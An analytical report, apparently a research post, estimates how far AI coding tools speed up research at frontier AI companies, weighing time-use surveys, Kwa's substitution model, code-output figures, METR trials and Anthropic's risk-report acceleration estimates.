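The figure used most directly in calculations of researcher uplift is 50 percent. Kwa used it as the pre-AI coding share when he estimated what Anthropic's extra code was worth. He described it as "roughly the median of what people I ask find reasonable", but didn't say how many people he had asked or what their jobs were. He wrote that he was very unsure of the number and that a more thorough analysis should vary it. He also defines coding loosely. He contrasts it with thinking, writing, experiments and communication, but elsewhere seems to include code review.

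There are firmer numbers for software developers, though their job differs from that of AI researchers. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for software teams, cites detailed activity surveys in which active coding takes 11 to 16 percent of working time. The 11 percent figure comes from a 2025 study of 484 Microsoft developers, who would ideally have spent 20 percent. *Knowledge Activation* also cites a figure of more than 60 percent under a broad definition that includes debugging and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). A commentator for the technology publisher O'Reilly estimates that writing code is about 20 percent of a developer's job, but is unsure whether that includes debugging and allows another 10 to 20 percentage points if it doesn't.

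*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) records how a researcher spent about 80 hours over ten days on a project in which AI agents generated multiple-choice exam questions. Building and operating the software pipeline took 52.5 percent of that time, preparing data 12.5 percent, and defining the research problem 10 percent.

| Source | Population and date | What counts as coding | Share of time |
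|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | One AI researcher, 2024 | Implementing, running and evaluating well-defined experiments | 60% |
| Owen | Another AI researcher, 2024 | The same | "Hours or days" in several months |
| Kwa | People he asked about AI research before AI tools, 2026 | Coding, loosely defined | 50% |
| *Knowledge Activation* | 484 Microsoft developers, 2025 | Active coding | 11% |
| *Knowledge Activation* | Software developers, several surveys | Active coding | 11–16% |
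| *Knowledge Activation* | Software developers | Coding, debugging, refactoring and similar work | Over 60% |
| O'Reilly | Software developers, undated | Writing code, perhaps with debugging | About 20% |
| *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* | One AI-assisted project, 2026 | Building and operating the pipeline | 52.5% |

No row in the table measures the share of working hours that researchers at a frontier company spent coding before they had AI tools, which is the number the formula requires. The closest figures come from single interviewees and an informal poll. Still, none of the estimates clearly reaches the 80 percent needed for a fivefold gain from faster coding alone.

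### Why the estimates differ

Differing definitions of coding probably explain more of the spread than anything else. One of Owen's interviewees estimated that debugging takes up 70 percent of coding time, if it includes everything that happens after the code first fails. At that rate, writing new code takes fewer than 10 of the 32 coding hours in the two-week project, or 16 percent of the labour. All 32 hours make up 53 percent, and including the four hours spent checking on the run raises the share to 60 percent. The researcher could therefore report any of these three shares for the same work. The surveys of software developers show a similar gap between active coding and the broad definition.

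A forecast about automated coding should use a definition of coding that matches what the AI can do. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) gives detailed instructions for estimating how much of a work task is programming. Debugging, writing tests and managing the release of code count, but planning, meetings, preliminary research and monitoring that leads to no immediate change in the code don't. AI 2027's superhuman coder can debug, so an estimate of coding's share of the work that leaves out debugging is too low for judging its effect. Monitoring is harder to classify because an agent can read logs and restart a crashed job, but deciding whether to continue a disappointing run takes research judgement.

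One researcher whom Forethought interviewed extended the word "bug" to experiments that work as intended but address a misguided question. Someone who counts time spent on such experiments as debugging will report a higher coding share, even though faster coding would only produce the misguided experiments sooner.

The share of time spent coding also varies by job. Research engineers mostly build and maintain systems, while research scientists spend more of their time on ideas and results, though one of Owen's interviewees said that most positions in AI now combine the two. If a company has 60 engineers who spend 70 percent of their time coding and 40 scientists who spend 30 percent, the average is 54 percent, and automating coding could speed up research by at most 2.2 times. This assumes that engineers who no longer have to code can take over some of the scientists' other work. If they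 can't, and every project needs both groups in the same proportions, the scientists' remaining work limits the speedup to 1.4 times, a bottleneck that the average doesn't show.

Academic and company researchers also run experiments of different sizes. In Owen's interviews, participants who worked at small scale barely mentioned running experiments as a separate task, while those who worked at large scale found it a major challenge. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs, and another said that much of the work was dealing with problems in large computer clusters and would never appear in a research paper. Much of this involves scripts and debugging, so counting it as coding raises coding's share of the work at companies that run large experiments.

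Finally, people are poor at remembering how they spent their time. Owen calls the participants' estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests recording screens instead. In a 2025 trial by METR, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. People who misjudge how long a task took may also misjudge which part took longest.

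Logs avoid errors of memory but miss some of the work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) notes that transcripts of coding agents exclude whatever people do without AI. If a researcher spent the morning with an agent and the afternoon discussing results at a whiteboard, the transcript would cover only the morning. Estimating coding's share of research from such transcripts would make research look like almost nothing but coding.

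### Shares measured after AI arrived

Amdahl's formula requires the share of time spent coding before AI, but most new data come from people who already use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the report on METR's trial, compares how developers spent their time with and without AI, using labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. A study that counted only active coding would find that coding's share had shrunk, while one that also counted prompting and reviewing might find little change.

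If the project itself stays the same, a simple formula converts the new share into the old one. Let *q* be coding's share of working time after AI, and *s* the coding speedup. Without AI the coding would have taken *s* times as long, so

pre-AI share = *qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*)

Suppose a company's researchers now spend 20 percent of their time on coding. If AI has already doubled the speed of coding, then coding took 33 percent of their time before AI, and if AI has made coding eight times faster, coding took 67 percent. The most that automating coding could speed up research, compared with before AI, is therefore 1.5 times in the first case and 3 times in the second. Using the unadjusted 20 percent would give 1.25 times in both cases.

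Researchers may also change how much they code. Kwa calculated how a pre-AI coding share of 50 percent would change under different assumptions about how easily code replaces other research work. Every row in the table below fits the same observed eightfold rise in code produced per person.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Coding speedup | Coding share after AI |
|---|---|---|
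| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% |
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% |

Researchers use the time AI saves them to think, plan and interpret if code is a poor substitute for other work, and to write even more code if it is a good substitute. The share of their time spent coding can therefore end up far below or far above the original 50 percent. Kwa considers 3.5 percent implausibly low for Anthropic, but he had no data on how its researchers divide their time. Such data would help show which row is closest to the truth.

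Two figures from after AI adoption are close to Kwa's 50 percent, but neither confirms it. The exam-question project spent 52.5 percent of its hours on the software pipeline. If AI made that work three times as fast, the same project without AI would have spent 77 percent of its hours on it, though people might not have thought the project worth doing. The 20 hours a week that people spend in Claude Code are also half of a 40-hour week, but Anthropic found that they increasingly use the tool to analyse data and write documents, so not all of those hours are coding.

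AI has also changed what kind of coding people do. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic quotes an engineer who now works on user interfaces and databases they would once have been scared to touch. Hours spent this way appear as coding in a time log today, but the engineer would not have done that work before AI.

### Tracking researchers' time

Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that companies measure directly how their researchers spend their time. Software on each researcher's computer would use AI to categorise what the person was doing. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each category, and how these change.

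Their suggested categories separate ordinary research from work with AI. The ordinary research categories include writing and debugging code, running and monitoring experiments, designing experiments, analysing results, reading, meetings, system design, and setting up infrastructure. Those for work with AI include prompting a coding assistant, reviewing AI output, and debugging the AI's behaviour. With this breakdown, a reader could calculate a coding share under a narrow or a broad definition instead of having to accept the company's choice.

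Chan and colleagues rate the proposal as moderately feasible. Companies would have to deal with employees' privacy concerns, and detailed figures might reveal their strategy to competitors. The software would miss work done away from the computer, such as solving a problem on a walk, and it couldn't distinguish tired skimming from hard thought. The share of time spent on each task could also shift because a company changed its priorities, even if AI had taken over no work. They recommend that outside organisations help by building the tracking tools.

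The software had not yet been written when they made the proposal. Data on how Anthropic's staff divide their time were apparently still not public in mid-2026, since Kwa described measuring this as a way to improve his estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI have published other indicators, such as the amount of merged code and how agents' activity is split among the phases of research, but these do not show how people spend their hours.

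A company that began tracking researchers' time now would also have missed the period before AI sped up coding, which matters most for Amdahl's formula. To work out the share of time spent coding then, it would need a good estimate of how much AI speeds up coding and how researchers have responded. It could instead ask some researchers to work without AI for a few weeks and record their time, but few might agree. According to Kwa, METR could not run a new randomised trial of AI's effect on productivity because developers were unwilling to give up their tools.

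## How far extra code becomes extra research

Under Amdahl's law, coding's share of the work sets a hard limit on the speedup only if extra code is useless without extra thinking to match it. If researchers can often build every version of an idea instead of working out which one to build, automating coding could speed up research well beyond that limit. The main evidence on how often they can do this is Anthropic's fast-growing output of code.

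### A high share of AI-written code

When AI writes 90 percent of a company's code, its engineers write only a tenth of it, but they don't necessarily work ten times as fast. The percentage doesn't measure how much code the company produces or how useful that code is. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day before AI. If AI now writes 90 of those lines, the gain depends on how long the engineer spends instructing the AI and checking its work. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 900 lines of dashboards that hardly anyone needs, AI's share is also 90 percent, but useful output has barely changed. Useful output has grown tenfold only if the 900 new lines are worth as much per line as the old 100.

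Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* made this argument in October 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in March that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. In the autumn he called this "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to many of its teams. Redwood Research, drawing partly on private conversations with employees, estimated that the company-wide average was nearer to 50 percent of merged lines, or closer to 90 percent with single-use scripts included. Even at 90 percent, it guessed, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. Staff may also raise AI's share of the code by using Claude as much as possible, both to learn how to work with it and to test the product.

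One reader replied that engineers are responsible for the quality of the code they merge. The reader argued that the gain could stay below two only if that quality had fallen a lot, and that a gain of less than four would be surprising. Neither side had data. The objection doesn't fully answer Redwood Research, because code review is better at catching code that doesn't work than working code that nobody needed.

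Claude's share of Anthropic's merged lines had risen above 80 percent by May 2026. Anthropic says its leaders' public figure of 90 percent or more was higher because it included scripts and experimental code. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's filing for its share sale says Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

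Figures from other companies are no easier to interpret, because some companies count new code, others count shipped code, and others count any work that AI assisted. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* lists AI's share of code as 75 percent at Google (up from 25 percent in October 2024), more than 65 percent of new code at Snap, and 20 to 30 percent in some of Microsoft's repositories.

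The volume of code is more informative than the share Claude wrote. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the remaining 20 percent would be 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Engineers who now leave most of their coding to Claude are unlikely to be typing more than before, so much of the remainder probably isn't handwritten. Anthropic confirms that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes automatically generated files. But converting even an accurate count of lines into an amount of research would require some rule.

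### How well code replaces thinking

Kwa proposed such a rule in July 2026. In his model, a researcher divides a fixed amount of working time between coding and everything else, and the results combine into research output:

*Y* = [β × *q*<sub>n</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − β) × *q*<sub>o</sub><sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is research output, *q*<sub>n</sub> is the amount of code, and *q*<sub>o</sub> is the amount of other work, each as a multiple of its level before AI. β (beta) is the coding share before AI, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Kwa then assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done. Under these assumptions, researcher uplift is

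*U* = [β × *g*<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − β)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

where *U* is the uplift and *g* is the coding speedup.

If σ is zero, both exponents become −1, and the formula turns into

*U* = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/*g*)

This is Amdahl's law, with β in place of *p* and *g* in place of *s*. At an elasticity of zero, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. The elasticity here is zero rather than 0.5 because Kwa, like Tadepalli, assumes people can move the time they save to other work. The exponent 1/(σ − 1) is undefined when σ is one, but the formula approaches *U* = *g*<sup>β</sup> as σ approaches one.

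For a coding share of 50 percent, the formula gives these uplifts:

| Elasticity σ | Coding 2 times faster | 8 times faster | 30 times faster | Coding free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.5 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 15.5 | No limit |

When coding takes no time, researchers can spend all their hours on other work, doubling the amount they do. At an elasticity of zero, output only doubles, because any code beyond what the other work needs is useless. At 0.5, unlimited code can also make each hour of other work up to twice as productive, so output can rise to at most 2 × 2 = 4 times its original level. At one, each doubling of coding speed raises output by 41 percent, without limit.

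The elasticity hardly matters when a tool only doubles coding speed, but with the superhuman coder's 30-fold speedup, it determines whether research goes 1.9 times as fast or at least 5.5 times as fast.

The right value of σ probably varies between kinds of research. Code can replace some of the analysis when a team is choosing between variants of an idea, but it helps much less when someone is deciding whether a small drop in a test score matters. Kwa's model also has no term for experiment compute, so the elasticity could be lower when a company's cluster is full than when it has spare processors.

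### What eight times the code implies

Nobody has measured σ for AI research, and Anthropic hasn't published a coding speedup in Kwa's sense. Kwa therefore works backwards from the amount of code. If *M* is the factor by which code output has grown, his model implies

*M* = *g*<sup>σ</sup> / *U*<sup>σ−1</sup>

For any assumed elasticity, you can calculate both the coding speedup and the uplift from *M*. Kwa set *M* to 8 and the coding share to 50 percent.

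This model cannot produce an eightfold increase if each unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Useful code could then grow only as fast as the other work. The other work can at most double, which happens when researchers stop spending any time on code, so useful code can at most double too. Kwa concludes that code and thinking must be able to replace each other to some degree.

Low elasticities above zero are possible but require very fast coding. An elasticity of 0.5 requires coding to be about 23 times faster, and 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimate for successive stages of software development, requires it to be about 270 times faster. Their elasticity and Kwa's describe different things, but a 270-fold speedup is implausible. This suggests either that research at Anthropic is less rigid than open-source software development or that much of the new code contributes little.

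Kwa finds that the uplift depends surprisingly little on the elasticity once the growth in code is known. If code grows eightfold, the uplift is 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.83 (the square root of 8) at 1, and 2.91 at 2. At 0.5, researchers move most of their coding hours to other work, which grows by about two-thirds. At 2, they spend more time on code and do only a third as much other work as before, but code is a good replacement for the work they dropped.

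This agreement depends on the number 8. For elasticities near one, Kwa derives the approximation

change in ln *U* ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when *M* equals *e*², or about 7.4, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. When *M* is 8, the expression is 0.08, so raising the elasticity by one changes the uplift by about 2 percent. This is why Kwa prefers code output to coding speedup as evidence. Someone who knew only that coding had become 30 times faster could not tell whether the uplift was 1.9 or 15.5.

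The estimate also treats all code as equally valuable. Kwa's more detailed version divides code into low-stakes code, such as a script for a single chart, and high-stakes code, such as changes to a large training run. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if AI makes work on the chart script 27 times faster, it makes work on the training code three times faster. He also assumes that the two kinds are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5.

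Suppose researchers used to split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code. An eightfold increase in total code then consists of about 12 times as much low-stakes code and four times as much high-stakes code. Because the shortage of high-stakes code limits how useful the rest is, the code as a whole is only about 6.2 times as useful as before, and the uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.49. The uplift is 2.33 if low-stakes code used to take 90 percent of coding time, and 2.66 if it took 30 percent. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible. His overall estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

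### Longer code and unneeded code

Eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much useful code, because AI systems often use more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate, though he calls it sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, and with that figure his model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

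Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the growth. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones. He admits that this could change if coding becomes so fast that researchers stop reading the code, because nobody would notice the bloat.

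Code that does something new but unimportant is harder to correct for. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of what AI adds. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do their pre-AI work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would have taken without AI. Uplift in value is how much more they accomplish with AI. Under simplifying assumptions, it lies between the other two.

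In METR's example, an engineer spends a day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the same work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. If the engineer still gives half the day to each activity, they produce four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 1.5. If the value of the work is the square root of documents times pull requests, which corresponds to an elasticity of one, value rises by a factor of 1.41.

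Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws fit the same scheme. If a researcher spends half of all working time on code both before and after coding becomes 30 times faster, Amdahl's law gives an uplift of 1.9 on old tasks, and Gustafson's law gives an uplift of 15.5 on new tasks. At an elasticity of one, the uplift in value is 5.5.

Uplift on new tasks can be very misleading when people take on work only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that time savings on these tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. One of the two researchers began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. AI saved him months on each app compared with writing it by hand. But he had built almost none before, even after earlier AI tools had made them quicker to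 build, so the apps can't have been worth much to him.

Kwa has seen similar work at METR, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. He argues that even this work has some minimum value. Most of his colleagues get less than a 25-fold speedup on it, and they choose to do it when they could be writing core code by hand. If they choose sensibly, work that would take an hour without AI must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core coding, though that is a small minimum. Kwa's formula already allows for falling returns to extra code, so he would lower his estimate only if the new code were worth even less than the formula implies.

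Some work that nobody would have done by hand is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. By that estimate, even if the engineer spent the whole month overseeing the fixes, Claude reduced the time needed by a factor of about 48. But Anthropic had never assigned anyone to spend four years on these errors, so it presumably valued the fixes at less than four years of a person's work. The fixes made the service more reliable for customers, but it is unclear how much they sped up research.

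Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents said that, on average, 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Examples included dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and exploration that would not have been worth doing by hand. In a separate analysis of usage records, 8.6 percent of Claude Code tasks were fixes for minor annoyances that people said they would normally put off.

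The 27 percent figure is rough. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, employees answered in bands 20 points wide, the lowest being 0 to 20 percent. If the company averaged the midpoints of the bands, someone who did no new work would have counted as 10 percent. The respondents were not anonymous, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply.

They also reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work and getting 50 percent more done. Together, these answers imply that about 16 percent of their work was new. If that work was worth nothing, and output was otherwise proportional to work, the productivity gain would shrink from 50 to about 26 percent. If it was worth as much as the rest, the gain would remain 50 percent. Some of the new work went directly into research. More than half of the pre-training team's use of Claude Code went to building new features, and much of that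 was running additional experiments, which need processors as well as code.

Epoch AI measured something close to uplift on new tasks at OpenAI, using the public repository for the company's coding agent, Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 pull requests, merged from April 2025 to June 2026, without AI. It took the median estimate for each, spread the hours over the days the contributor worked on the change, and added them up for each of 41 core contributors.

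| Quarter | Days worked, all core contributors | At least 12 hours of unassisted work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more on one day in 12 than an unassisted engineer could have in 24 hours. Nearly all the increase came after the end of 2025, as it did at Anthropic. But on three-quarters of days, the merged changes would have taken less than 12 hours by hand. An engineer who spends four hours a day on code and merges 12 hours' worth has become three times as fast at coding new tasks, so the data fit a modest speedup on most days and a much larger one on a few.

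Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time AI saves, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates is 2.5 times the lowest, which is enough to move many days from one column to another. Codex is also a software product, so its repository contains little of the experimental code that researchers write.

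### Hours, shares and a dissenting colleague

Kwa infers the usefulness of code from the time people spend on it, which works only if they spend their time well. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5, coding has become eight times faster, and researchers still spend half their hours on it out of habit or enjoyment. They would produce eight times as much code, the same increase Anthropic reports, but their uplift would be 1.8, whereas Kwa's method would give 2.75. His argument against fixed proportions has the same weakness, because a team can always write code it has no use for.

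There are reasons to suspect some misallocation. Kwa himself thinks that coding with AI is often more fun than coding used to be. Developers in METR's trial also misjudged whether AI was speeding them up, although they had less experience with it than Anthropic's staff have now. But Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

The assumed coding share matters more than the elasticity. At an elasticity of one, the uplift from eight times as much code is 8<sup>β</sup>:

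| Coding share before AI | Uplift from eight times as much code |
|---|---|
| 11% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 70% | 4.3 |

The uplift is more than twofold only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time. Kwa's estimate that it took up 50 percent came from an informal poll. Using the Microsoft developers' figure of 11 percent instead would remove most of the gain, although that figure covers only active coding.

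Kwa considers two other problems less likely to matter. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the past 12 months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors dropped out. And AI might speed up trivial code but not important code, though he finds this hard to believe when people write so little of either by hand. The eightfold figure is also an average, so a few extremely prolific people could account for much of it.

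His estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22, though the increase would not come from automated coding.

Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him. Nate Rush agreed that a twofold uplift for an individual researcher was plausible, but thought Kwa had drawn too strong a conclusion from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Rush argued, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa thinks only very large effects of this kind would bring the uplift below two, but Rush's two modest corrections are enough. Rush was also more worried about which employees the average covers. Anthropic could settle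 much of this dispute by sampling its own code, checking how far it can be shortened without losing any function, and asking which projects anyone still uses.

### From 8 times to 45 times

The eightfold figure is already out of date. Business Standard reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic's engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That is at least 5.6 times the second-quarter figure.

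Kwa's method gives a much less stable estimate for 45, because 45 is far from *e*². The bracketed term in his approximation rises from 0.08 to about 3.4, which makes the estimated uplift roughly 40 times as sensitive to the elasticity. The table shows the results of his formulas for both figures, again assuming a coding share of 50 percent.

| Elasticity σ | Uplift, 8 times the code | Uplift, 45 times the code | Coding speedup needed for 45 times the code |
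|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 550 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 116 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 27 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 23 |

The larger estimates deserve little trust. Infobae notes that the filing doesn't make clear how much of the code reaches production without human changes, and that Anthropic acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The June report counted merged lines, while the filing refers to code contributed, so the different measures could explain part of the jump. Code output that grows more than fivefold in a quarter is also more likely to include work that nobody would have paid for before.

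Still, only very large corrections would justify dismissing the increase entirely. Rush's corrections for length and low value together reduce the increase by a factor of three, which leaves 15 times as much real code and an uplift between 3.2 and 4.7 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. For the uplift to fall below two at an elasticity of one, 11 of today's lines would have to be worth less than one line from 2024.

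The elasticities in the table imply very different amounts of time spent on code. If the 45-fold figure is accurate and staff use their time well, Kwa's model implies that Anthropic's engineers now spend about 4 percent of their time on code if the elasticity is 0.5, 50 percent if it is 1, and 96 percent if it is 2.

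## What has been measured inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The amount of code a company merges is only indirect evidence of how fast its research is progressing. Companies and outside evaluators have also asked researchers how much more they get done with AI, estimated how long the same work would have taken without it, and tracked how quickly new models improve. For Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, these methods produced multipliers between about 1.5 and 12.

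### Why self-reports run high

METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to distrust what people report about their own speed. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), 16 experienced developers listed tasks they needed to do in large open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards estimated that it had saved 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

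Models have improved so much since then that the measured slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement still matters, because METR knows of no other study that compared people's estimates of their gains with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. This trial is therefore the only known basis for correcting newer surveys for overconfidence.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much faster AI let them complete tasks and, separately, how much more valuable their work had become. For one measure of value, respondents estimated how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question's wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. METR had expected such a gap, since people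 use AI for many quick tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also put their gain for March 2025 at 1.3, although developers in METR's trial worked more slowly with AI at about that time.

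METR analyzed transcripts of 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026, instead of relying on their memory. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each session's successful results. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent on the session, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio kept more than two agents working at once on average, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5.

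METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on real productivity gains. In most of the 34 cases it checked, the AI model estimated a longer time than people did. Some of the work also mattered little. In one sample of eight pull requests, about 47 percent of the estimated hours went to work that the staff member would not have done without AI. If such work had no value, a fourfold time saving would amount to a productivity gain of about 2.1 times.

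The ratios also cover only the hours people spend with the agent. In METR's example, a researcher codes for four hours with a fourfold time saving and then sits in meetings for four hours. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall factor is 2.5 by Gustafson's way of counting. If coding took up half of the working day before AI as well, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.6 for the old workload with the same tool.

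### Anthropic's estimates from February to November

Anthropic at first relied on small staff surveys, and those it reported for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. In February 2026, it cited such a survey in a risk report arguing that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and considered the survey poor evidence because it had few participants, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

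METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research substantially long before then. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's case also depended heavily on material the public could not see, including internal tests of research skill and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

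Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic notes that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling its researchers' productivity. The threshold therefore concerns R&D speedup, and researcher uplift could exceed 2x well before R&D speedup did.

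In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which had access to both versions, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures and thought "roughly 2" would have been a more informative summary for the public.

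METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, nevertheless leaned towards thinking the models had not.

The estimates in Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes with new models, use later data. The newsletter thezvi reports the figure from the Claude Opus 5.5 card, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the one from the Claude Haiku 5.5 card.

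| Document, 2026 | Pace of progress compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Private risk report, August | Just below 2, possibly above |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, autumn | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 |

The September figure is a lower bound, so it does not mean that progress had slowed since August. The August estimate also relied on leading indicators, which are signs of faster research that appear before a new model does. Benchmark scores come later, because a company has to finish the research and train a model before testing it. Anthropic acknowledged this delay on 2 November in a filing for its share sale, where it wrote that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

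A week later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. The next day, 10 November, Anthropic stated in another filing that it had met the threshold. The statements are compatible because Anthropic based the second on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

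### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, and records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and is not paid for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

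METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The current rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

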